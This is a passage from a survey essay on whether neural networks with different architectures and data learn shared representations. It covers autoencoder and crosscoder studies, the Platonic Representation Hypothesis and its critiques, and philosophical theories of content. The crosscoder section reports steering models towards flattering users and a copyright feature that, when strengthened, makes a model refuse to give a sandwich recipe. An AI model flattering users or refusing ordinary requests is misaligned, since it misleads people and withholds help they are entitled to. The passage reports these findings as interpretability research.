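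Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders trained from different random seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in one dictionary still appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in another dictionary responded to groups of letters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. If someone had trained the second dictionary on Mamba, they might have concluded that Mamba lacked the legal feature.

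Autoencoders trained from different seeds shared fewer features when their dictionaries were larger, and more when they were trained for longer. Those with the kind of penalty described at the start of this report, which Wang, Ge and colleagues also used, shared more features than a popular newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier studies of the older type, with smaller dictionaries, had found that over 90 per cent of features were shared between seeds.

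Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. They also describe how autoencoders can create a false match. Another team had reported good matches between features in neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the developers that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same random seed, which may partly explain the matches.

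In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a less pessimistic explanation. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a newly trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns. Together, however, they reflected structure that did reappear, so they were not just noise.

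Suppose some of a model's activations lie in a plane. One dictionary of features might cover it with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, since positive amounts of these can reach any point in the plane. Another might use 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of the features would count as shared, even though both dictionaries describe the same plane. A comparison between two models should therefore look for shared planes and higher-dimensional subspaces as well as shared single features.

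### Crosscoders for unrelated models

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models, so researchers don't have to match two separate ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* applies the method to two models with no known common ancestor, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first aligned the tokens. They then trained the crosscoder on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the models' middle layers.

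To check the alignment, they took a direction in Llama, found without the crosscoder, that makes it flatter the user. They picked the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it and took a weighted average of those features' directions in Qwen. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in a very similar way. The flattery direction had a cosine of at most 0.38 with any single feature in the dictionary, so the crosscoder had not learned that direction as a feature.

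The crosscoder also found features that seemed to exist in only one model. Strengthening one Qwen feature made the model repeat the Chinese government's positions, and weakening it led to more truthful answers about Tiananmen Square. A Llama feature had a similar effect on claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controlled its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it too far made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a sandwich recipe.

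To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers fitted a linear map between the two models without using the crosscoder, and used it to transfer the feature's direction to the other model. If the transferred direction did not produce similar behaviour there, the feature got a high score for exclusivity. These political and copyright features all got the highest score. But the test has the same weakness as a failed stitch, because a better map might have succeeded. A high score also means only that Llama has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's, so Llama may still have a concept of the Chinese government's positions.

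The results also depended on the seed. Three crosscoders with the same settings all found the main Chinese political feature, but only two found the American one. Most of the features labelled exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method to find candidates for further investigation.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) used another crosscoder to compare an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts. It reports that the crosscoder accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in the two models' activations and found fewer features specific to the mixture model than to the ordinary one. Nobody has yet checked what those features mean. Because standard crosscoders favour shared features, the 87 per cent figure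 is only weak evidence that the models are alike.

The researchers make no claim about whether the political features in the Chinese and American models came from deliberate training or from the text in their training data. Neither Meta nor Alibaba has published the full training data for these models, so outsiders can't say how similar their learning histories are. Boyle's question has no precise answer for many of the models people most want to compare, because their training records are private.

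### Vision models and the brain

Vision researchers have compared many more architectures, but often by measuring how well each model predicts activity in the human brain. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) did this for 224 models. They chose models that let them compare groups differing in only one respect, such as architecture, training objective or training images.

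Conwell and colleagues compared models with the brain in two ways. They predicted the brain's responses to pictures from weighted sums of a model's activations, which took over 1.8 billion regressions. They also compared the distances between pictures in the model with the distances between the same pictures in the brain, much as Laakso and Cottrell had done with colours. They found that convolutional networks and transformers predicted the brain almost equally well. So did models with very different objectives, such as learning from pictures alone or from pictures with captions. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect on how well a model predicted the brain.

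The kind of images a model is trained on may matter more than the number. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* describes a large study in which models trained on photographs of objects matched the brain much better than models trained only on places or faces. Training on a much larger version of ImageNet instead of the standard one made no significant difference.

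Two vision models with different architectures, trained on the same pictures, can both resemble the brain without having similar representations, because each can resemble it in a different way. If the brain's distances between pictures depend equally on two unrelated properties, such as whether a thing is alive and how big it is, one model might capture only the first and another only the second. Each would then have a correlation of about 0.71 with the brain and zero with the other model.

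If two models' distances each have a correlation of *r* with the brain's, the correlation between the models can be as low as 2*r*² − 1. This minimum is 0.62 when *r* is 0.9, so the models must be fairly similar. But it falls to −0.5 when *r* is 0.5, so the models' distances could be uncorrelated or even negatively correlated.

Weighted sums make it even easier for different models to match the brain, because the fitting procedure can pick out whatever part of a model happens to predict brain activity. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* that nine different architectures could all predict activity in a high-level visual area well after training and fitting. Conwell and colleagues found that many of their models predicted the brain about equally well despite having clearly different representations, and suggested that the standard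 methods may be too flexible.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, both across networks and with the brain. They found a set of dimensions that the networks shared, and these were also the ones that best matched the brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

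This finding is direct evidence that networks of different designs share some representations. It also shows that a brain score measures little of what a network represents. If fewer than ten dimensions account for most of the score, two networks could have nearly equal scores and differ in everything else they represent. Because these networks also varied in their training data, the shared dimensions can't be attributed to similar learning histories unless "similar" is defined broadly. Training on natural images of almost any kind may be enough to produce them.

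Architecture affects what a network learns in at least some cases. Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, trained three kinds of network from scratch on biological images, without labels: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and Fourier neural operators, which analyse an image as a combination of waves. The choice of architecture influenced the size of the structures that the features captured. A biologist therefore can't assume that networks trained on the same images will pick out the same structures or the same level of detail.

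## Vision models and language models compared

Pythia and Mamba have different architectures, but both learned from the same collection of text. A vision model trained on photographs and a language model trained on text have no training data in common. If their representations still match, two networks can share representations without having learned from similar data.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the representations of vision models and language models become more alike as the models improve. According to the hypothesis, networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and better models of either should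 increasingly resemble a model of the objects.

### Why pictures and text might lead to the same geometry

Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur close together from things paired at random. Huh and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, the best such network gives two observations a and b activations whose inner product is

f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

Here P(a, b) is how often a and b occur close together, P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs, and c is a constant.

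Suppose cows and grass each make up 10 per cent of what a camera records. If they were unrelated, they would make up 1 per cent of neighbouring pairs. If they actually make up 4 per cent, the logarithm of the ratio of the actual figure to the expected one is log 4, or 1.39. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence. Sentences about cows and grass then occur together as often as the pictures do, so a network trained only on sentences also learns the value 1.39. The same is true of every other pair, so a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the sentences place everything at the same distances.

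Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues concede that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they doubt that words can convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse. But they found some support for shared representations when they studied colours. They arranged colours by how often the colours occur near each other in photographs, and compared this with the arrangement in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

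"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why real networks might converge as they grow. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And although larger networks could fit the data in more ways, they may have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

The first two fit earlier results, in which networks were more alike across random seeds when they were wider or trained on more tasks. The third is harder to reconcile with the trained skull network, which reproduced a symmetrical picture without using symmetry until the very end. All three apply even when two networks have dissimilar data, as long as each has enough data about the same world.

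### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis by running vision models on pictures from Wikipedia and language models on their captions. The language models came from the BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were all vision transformers, but they were trained with different objectives. For example, some had learned to name what a picture shows, others to fill in hidden patches, and the CLIP models to match pictures with captions.

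To compare two models, Huh and colleagues look at which items each model places close together. For every picture, they find the k other pictures with the most similar activations in the vision model. For its caption, they find the k other captions with the most similar activations in the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

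score = (1/n) × Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here n is the number of picture–caption pairs, A(i) and B(i) are the two lists for pair i, and |A(i) ∩ B(i)| is the number of items on both.

When k is 3, the vision model's nearest neighbours for a photograph of a lighthouse might be photographs of another lighthouse, a church tower and a chimney. The language model's nearest neighbours for the photograph's caption might be the captions of that second lighthouse, a harbour and a lifeboat. The lists share one item out of three, so this photograph scores 0.33.

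If the two models' representations were unrelated, the expected score would be k/(n − 1). The experiment used n = 1,024 pairs and k = 10, so the expected score by chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score, which raises the chance level somewhat.

Scores between vision models and language models tended to be higher for better models of either kind. But the highest score was only 0.16, so the two models had fewer than two neighbours in ten in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

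### Correcting for chance

Chance inflates CKA, the measure based on whole layers, more than it inflates the neighbour score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider networks get higher CKA scores even if their activations are random. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers that each vary equally in 100 directions have an expected CKA of about 100/1,023, or 0.10. With 500 directions each, it is about 0.49. The chance level of the neighbour score doesn't depend on width.

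Deeper networks also have an advantage, because the score is the highest among all pairs of layers, and they have more pairs. Two models with 48 layers each have 2,304 pairs, compared with 144 for two models with 12 layers each. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so scores could rise with size even if representations did not become more alike.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one. They compute all the scores again, take the highest, and repeat this many times. The threshold τ is roughly the value that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed. If s is the original score, the corrected score is

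max[0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)]

A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the quality of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They found the same difference between the two measures when they compared language models with video models, provided the video models were large enough.

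The models' representations became more similar in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. They regard this as refining the Platonic hypothesis, since models with identical distances would also have identical neighbours.

### More pictures

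In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If 1,024 pictures include only two lighthouses, both models will probably pair them, because no other picture is as similar. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find lighthouses photographed from the same angle, and the language model can find captions about the same stretch of coast.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection in this way in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With k still at 10, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for the larger collection, but the models agree on hardly any close neighbours. When k grew in proportion to the collection, the score stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad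 categories but not fine detail.

The researchers also found that recent language models don't continue the upward trend. Models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge were not correspondingly more similar to the vision model. The trend partly continued when the researchers ranked the language models by how well the models predict text.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that a larger collection with the same k is a stricter test, so some of the fall comes from the change of scale. They also measured how quickly the score falls for different kinds of pair, using collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned images. The table gives their typical rates, converted to the change in score each time the collection doubles.

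| Pair of models | Change in score per doubling |
|---|---|
| Two Pythia models from different seeds | −1% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −33% |
| Chance | −50% |

Boyle's suggestion would predict this order. The more similar the learning histories, the better the agreement survives a stricter test.

The comparison isn't entirely fair because two vision models receive the same picture, while a language model receives only a caption. If the caption doesn't mention the angle of the photograph, the language model can't use the angle to choose neighbours, whatever it has learned. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models improved as the captions got longer, but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. By then, CKA had reached 83 to 92 per cent of its value for two vision models, but a measure based on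 the order of all the distances had reached only 51 to 58 per cent. Missing information in the captions therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not all.

### Which items are close, and how close

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues conflated two distinctions. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could therefore explain why only the neighbour score keeps its trend.

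You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins every item to all the others, directly or through other items. They counted the links shared by the vision model's tree and the language model's tree. After correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models still had significant overlap, and larger models generally had more. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, this trend weakened, both for the trees and for local neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which items go together, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

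But the tree is less global than it looks. It must connect every item, and each item's shortest link is to its nearest neighbour, so the tree includes all of those links. Shi and colleagues found that they made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance in nearly all model pairs, but there was no clear evidence that they increased with model size.

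Shi and colleagues also question whether Gröger and colleagues' correction is fair to CKA. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 and its threshold is 0.10, while a larger model's are 0.45 and 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.21, so the larger model now appears less similar. If the layer behind its 0.45 has a chance level of only 0.10, most of the drop from 0.45 to 0.21 comes from the chance scores of other layers.

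Something like this seems to happen in real models. The correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 among the LLaMA models, but barely changed it in the Pythia family, where the raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only last layers, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. Their explanation is incomplete, because correcting each pair of layers before choosing the best one also reversed the LLaMA trend, which they had not expected. They consider it an open question whether global geometry converges.

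The trend in the neighbour score isn't entirely secure either. Huh and colleagues trimmed extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out that step and compared the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models with vision models, larger language models were less similar to the vision models on both measures. There is good evidence that vision and language models agree on broad neighbourhoods more than would be expected by chance, but the evidence that they agree more as they get larger depends on several choices in the analysis.

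### Translating between text models

A stronger claim is that some models' geometry is similar enough to translate between them without matched examples. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on text-embedding models, which turn a passage into one list of numbers for uses such as search. The study used a million embeddings from each of two models, but the two sets came from different passages.

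vec2vec learns to translate between two models' embeddings through a shared intermediate space. A second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and vec2vec is trained to produce translations that this network misclassifies as real. vec2vec is also trained so that translating an embedding there and back returns roughly the original, and so that similar passages remain similar after translation.

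Points in two models can be matched without labels if they form the same irregular shape. If three points form a triangle with sides of 1, 3 and 3.16 in both models, there is only one way to lay one triangle on the other. Calvo Garzón's equally spaced colours could be matched in several ways, but real collections of text seem irregular enough to avoid this ambiguity.

The table shows how often an embedding was closest to the right one among 8,192 candidates. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and Wikipedia text, then tried it on medical records.

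| From and to | Questions and Wikipedia, untranslated | Questions and Wikipedia, translated | Medical records, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTE to E5 | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 0% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of convergence, because those embeddings matched before anyone translated them. GTE, Stella and E5 are all built on BERT, which probably explains their similarity.

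The other rows are more impressive, since Granite and GTR are built on different models. But the translations were much less reliable on medical records, so the match vec2vec found was partly specific to the kind of text it was trained on. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. *mini-vec2vec (2025)* addresses the same translation problem with linear transformations.

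Jha and colleagues limit their claim to networks with the same objective and type of input. Their results therefore show how similar the geometry of representations can become under similar training, but not whether pictures and text lead to the same representations. According to Koepke and colleagues, researchers have matched pictures with text without using paired examples only in restricted settings, such as collections with 100 classes.

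### What the shared structure is about

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if a vision model and a language model gave every item the same neighbours, however large the collection, this would not settle what either model represents.

Fodor raised a problem about what mental states represent. Dogs usually cause a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. The state might represent dogs, so that the horse caused a mistake, or it might represent anything that is either a dog or a horse in poor light, so that there was no mistake. Knowing what causes the state doesn't settle which of these it represents, and neither does finding a second system whose state has the same causes.

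A vision model and a language model could group the same items together while relying on different features. The vision model's activations for photographs of dogs may depend on fur, leads and lawns, while the language model's activations for the captions may depend on the word "dog" and the words around it. Landau and Keren recommend finding out what the activations do, including which later parts of the network use them and how they contribute to success at a task. Researchers could then use theories that tie content to function to learn more about what the activations represent.

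They also cite Gröger and colleagues' correction as a practical case of the same problem, because some of the apparent alignment was spurious. But the correction only removes chance similarity between two sets of activations. Even a perfectly calibrated score showing that two models are far more alike than chance would not settle whether their states are about dogs, so the philosophical problem would remain.

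Landau and Keren's criticism applies mainly to the claim that networks are recovering the structure of reality. They accept that the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis (2026)* objects that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues describe it, isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. The weaker claim avoids this objection too, because it requires only that models become more like each other.

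### Crows and apes

A vision model and a language model that were trained separately share no weights, so biologists would call any similarity between them analogy rather than homology. Their representations could not belong to the same kind on a strict view that requires common ancestry, like the view many biologists take of species.

Fettahoğlu (2024), in *Cognition As a Natural Kind*, rejects that view for psychology, citing corvids (the crow family) and apes. New Caledonian crows make tools, and chimpanzees fish for termites. Crows, ravens and chimpanzees can all wait for a better reward. But the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 300 million years ago, and researchers don't think it had cognition. Birds also lack the prefrontal cortex that mammals use for these abilities, and instead use a region that seems to have evolved separately.

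Fettahoğlu argues that cognition is nevertheless one natural kind, because it is what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a real pattern. Such a pattern lets us describe many cases more briefly than by listing them, and predict new ones. If an animal shows several signs of flexible behaviour, we can expect others in untested situations. Fettahoğlu also argues that cognition requires a cluster of abilities, which the common ancestor probably lacked. This answers the possible objection that the ancestor must have had *some* cognition because cognition evolved gradually.

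This is a good reason not to insist on common descent, and Boyle also allows for kinds that don't depend on it. But the cluster consists of behavioural abilities, and the brain structures behind them differ between crows and apes, so the two could share cognition without sharing the vehicles of their representations.

The prediction test also has mixed results for vision and language models. If a language model places two captions in the same broad region, a vision model will often do the same with the pictures they describe. That may be enough to treat the models' broad categories as one kind. But trying to use a caption to predict which of millions of pictures are closest to the one it describes would nearly always fail, so the case for a shared kind is much weaker at that level of detail.

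### One world, two records

The learning histories of vision models and language models may not be separate, because photographs and captions record the same world. Millikan counts exposure to the very same environment as a historical relation, so she might accept that the two kinds of model are historically related. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models (2026)* makes a similar assumption about networks that predict how a scene will change. It proposes that capable models of the same environment should converge, and reports supporting evidence and limits connected to architecture.

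The vision and language models that Huh and colleagues compared share more than the world their data describe. People chose what to photograph and what to write about, and Koepke and colleagues say that models trained on overlapping internet data can be expected to agree on broad categories. Some of the vision models learned from labels, which are words. The vision and language models also share a basic design, the transformer. These comparisons therefore vary the type of data, but the models' histories are not otherwise independent.

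Some results suggest that overlap in training data affects how well vision models match language models. The CLIP models, which learned from captions as well as pictures, matched language models best, and the match weakened after further training to classify pictures. Koepke and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, in which alignment depended on how much information two types of data shared.

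The experiments with longer captions are less relevant here because they changed the models' test inputs, not their training data. A more direct experiment would be to remove every mention of animals from a language model's training text and measure whether its agreement with a vision model fell more for animals than for buildings.

If the overlap explains the match, vision and language models aren't a counterexample to Boyle's suggestion. But if any two records of the same world count as similar training data, almost every pair of networks has a similar history in that respect, and the suggestion would not help to pick out the pairs that share representations. It is more useful if similarity comes in degrees. Vision and language models would then have slightly similar histories, which fits their agreement on broad categories. Two seeds of one language model would have very similar histories,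 which fits the fact that their agreement persists as the collection grows.

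## Copied, hand-set and accidental networks

The networks compared so far had different weights, so knowing their histories could help someone guess what was inside them. Anyone who already has a network's weights can work out what it does without knowing its past. But some philosophers think a state's history helps determine what it represents. If they are right, two networks with identical weights can represent different things, and Boyle's question about learning histories would still matter after researchers had measured everything inside both.

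Imagine four networks, each with exactly the same weights as the cat and dog classifier.

- **Trained.** Gradient descent produced the weights from labelled photographs.
- **Copied.** Someone emailed the trained network's file to another computer.
- **Hand-set.** An engineer who had never seen the trained network worked out suitable weights and typed them in.
- **Chance.** A random-number generator that nobody was using to build a classifier happened to produce the same file.

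People can write weights by hand for simple tasks. Tracr, for example, compiles a program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The chance network is purely imaginary. If each of the classifier's 78,600 weights is stored in 16 bits, the odds of producing them all at random are one in 2^1,257,600, a number with more than 378,000 digits.

All four networks give the same answers and would score perfectly on every measure of similarity in the earlier comparisons. The copy has a learning history through the original, and the engineer had reasons for choosing the hand-set weights, but nothing in the chance network's past is related to cats or dogs.

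### Why content might depend on history

Fodor's horse, seen in poor light, activates the same brain state that a dog would. This is an example of what philosophers call the disjunction problem, which also arises if the classifier's fur direction responds to shaggy rugs. If a state represents whatever causes it, the direction represents "fur or shaggy rug", and no network could ever misrepresent anything. A theory of content therefore has to explain why a state represents only some of its causes.

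Fodor's own solution depends on what would happen under various conditions, not on history, so it gives all four networks the same contents. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) illustrate it with a painted mule that makes someone think of a zebra. The mule has this effect only because zebras do, but zebras would have it even if mules didn't, so the thought is about zebras. The solution is hard to apply to the four networks because the fur direction responds to both fur and rugs, and neither response clearly depends on the other. Both use the same weights, and an engineer could probably adjust those weights to weaken either response while keeping most of the other.

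In Goldstein and Levinstein's summary of Fred Dretske's solution, a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the relevant learning period. If the classifier was first shown a shaggy rug after training, the rug did not help determine what the state represents, so the response to it is a mistake. This account suits networks rather well because their training usually stops at a definite moment.

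However, on Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that fur is present only if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of fur given the state is 1. If 2 per cent of the photographs that strongly activated the direction at the end of training showed rugs, strong activation carried only the information that there was fur or a rug, and the disjunction problem returns. Some philosophers require only that a state raise the probability of what it represents. But a state that raises the probability of fur also raises the probability of leads and sofas, so this requirement does not single out fur as what the state represents.

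Ruth Millikan appeals to natural selection and to how a system uses a state. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, describes the general form of her theory. One part of a system produces a state R, and another part, the consumer, responds with some behaviour B. R represents a condition C if C is the condition under which B fulfils the consumer's function. For example, a signal in a frog's brain makes the frog's tongue shoot out in a certain direction. The tongue catches food only if an insect is there, so the signal represents an insect in that place. If a speck of dirt causes the signal, the frog has made a mistake.

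Theories of this type, which explain content by function, are called teleosemantic. Most of them take a trait's function to be the effect it was selected for, but they can still disagree about content. Karen Neander holds that a toad's perceptual state represents small, dark, moving things, because the toad evolved to respond to those. The same disagreement arises for the classifier, whose output layer uses the fur direction to choose a label. If activating the direction mainly raises the score for "cat", Millikan's approach suggests that the direction represents cats, while Neander's suggests that it represents fur.

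### Swampman

Donald Davidson's Swampman, from 1987, is the best-known challenge to historical theories. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. Swampman would seem to notice that the water is wet and would head for the dry bank. But evolution did not shape it and it has never learned anything, so on Millikan's and Dretske's theories, none of its states represents anything. The chance network is the same case with a classifier in place of a person.

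Papineau defends the historical view, but he accepts that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works in the present. Some rival theories define functions by what currently helps an organism flourish, and they seem to explain behaviour equally well. Papineau's claim is about what representation is. People recognise water by its look and taste, but scientists discovered that it is H₂O, and a different liquid with the same look and taste would not be water. Similarly, he argues, science has found that the systems we recognise as representing things all have histories of selection. Swampman has no such history, so on this view it would only seem to represent things.

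Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the comparison fails. Being H₂O makes something water because it explains how water behaves. Water is also the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the earth, but that isn't what makes it water. A brain's present structure explains how it behaves now, and Swampman shares that structure.

Papineau replies that the essence of a kind explains why certain properties occur together across its members, rather than how each member comes to have them. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have acute senses and large mouths or beaks, and all can swoop. Anatomy explains how a particular bat swoops, but the combination recurs in unrelated animals because natural selection adapted them all to catch insects in flight.

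He thinks representation is a kind of this sort. Eyes evolved separately dozens of times, yet representational systems across the animal world share five features:

- Internal states guide behaviour that suits external conditions.
- The system has a range of such states for a range of conditions.
- It can recognise one condition from many different stimuli.
- It uses intermediate representations, such as edges in vision.
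- Conditioning adjusts its responses.

Selection for fitting behaviour to circumstances is the common cause of this cluster, so Papineau takes a history of such selection to be the essence of representation. He concludes that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

The argument gives a good reason to group representational systems by their history, but a weaker reason to exclude a single exception. Someone who treated the chance network as a normal classifier would never mispredict its answers. They would be wrong only if they expected the generator's next file to classify cats too. Training on the same photographs with a new seed would probably produce another working classifier, whereas the generator would produce noise. Knowing how a network was made therefore helps us infer from it what others made the same way will do, even when it doesn't improve our predictions about that network.

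Papineau also says that his argument depends on Swampman being imaginary. If the world contained many such creatures, scientists would not have found that all representational systems have a history of selection. Copied and hand-set networks are real, but they may not be counterexamples. Copies of *Moby Dick* are alike because they derive from one original, and a copied network can be linked to its original's training in the same way. Papineau also allows functions to derive from other functions. If human planning has the function of satisfying desires, weights that an engineer planned may inherit a function from it, which leaves only the chance network without a function from any source.

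Nicholas Shea's 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives learning a larger role. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière cite it for the view that learning can supply the necessary history even without selection. If so, Swampman could acquire representations as soon as it began to learn things such as which berries made it ill.

The same reasoning has the odd implication that the chance network could gain content without changing. Suppose someone trains it further on the original photographs, but its weights are already so good that training leaves them unchanged. Natural selection can give a trait a function by preserving it, so training might give the weights a function in the same way, and the network would then gain content.

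### What the theories imply for the four networks

Cappelen and Dever (2021) designed another theory with artificial systems in mind. In *Making AI Intelligible*, they imagine a network called SmartCredit that rates loan applicants. They argue that searching its weights for whatever makes an output mean "high risk" is like examining a dollar bill's molecules to find out why it is valuable. In both cases, the answer lies largely in how people use the thing and what it is connected to.

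Cappelen and Dever adapt Saul Kripke's theory of names. On his account, "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because someone gave him the name and others passed it on, even if some of them had false beliefs about him. Nobody names anything in SmartCredit's training, but people label past applicants as high or low risk, and the training procedure rewards outputs that match the labels. They propose that this process connects the outputs to the property of being high risk.

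Cappelen and Dever also discuss cases close to the copied and hand-set networks. In one, someone trains a network on photographs of ducks in Oslo and emails it to Austin. In another, a program takes a network that recognises Pacific black ducks and rewrites its weights so that it recognises eider ducks, without training it on any. They ask whether the first network's outputs are about ducks and whether the second's are about eiders, and leave both questions open. They find it plausible that many such questions have no answer until people settle on ways of interpreting these systems.

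None of these philosophers discussed exactly these four networks, so the table extends their theories to show whether the fur direction would represent anything.

| Basis of content | Trained | Copied | Hand-set | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present dependence (Fodor) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning (Dretske) | Yes | Only through the original | No | No |
| Selection (Millikan, Papineau) | Yes, if training is selection | Yes, through the original | Perhaps, through the engineer | No |
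| Labelled training (Cappelen and Dever) | Yes | Probably | Unsettled | No |

The hand-set network is the hardest to classify. Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that the symbols in a traditional computer program have meaning only for the people who interpret them. In SHRDLU, a 1968 program that moved imaginary blocks in response to typed instructions, the programmers decided which symbol stood for a block. The hand-set network's states may likewise have only the meaning its engineer gave them, while the same states in the trained network have a meaning of their own.

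### Whether training gives states functions

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like natural selection to satisfy teleosemantic theories. Selection preserves traits that help an organism survive and reproduce, and training favours weights that reduce error. In the simplest form of gradient descent, each step changes a weight w by

Δw = −η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the error on the current examples, ∂L/∂w is how fast the error rises as the weight rises, and η sets the size of the step. A weight's final value is its random starting value plus the sum of these steps, so any change in the weight came from its effect on the error.

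This also implies that some parts of a trained network have no function. For a weight that connects a pixel to a middle unit, ∂L/∂w is proportional to the pixel's brightness. If one corner pixel was black (value 0) in every training photograph, its 100 weights kept their random starting values, assuming no penalty on large weights. They could still affect the answer for a new photograph with a bright corner, but training did not select them for that effect.

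Mutations in evolution are random, whereas gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant, since both processes create a standard by which a system can succeed or fail. Evolution also works on a population of competing variants, whereas ordinary training adjusts a single network. That matters only if selection requires competition. The issue doesn't arise for Dretske's theory, because it relies on learning.

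Even if training gives a model's states functions, those functions may not concern the world. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, and a model can do this well or badly regardless of what is happening outside the text. Its states might therefore represent only facts about text.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be a *means* of predicting text. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. So the network used this information, and training presumably favoured the internal states that carried it because they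 improved its predictions.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that next-token prediction gives a model functions directed at the world. He imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would presumably still learn to predict the next token well.

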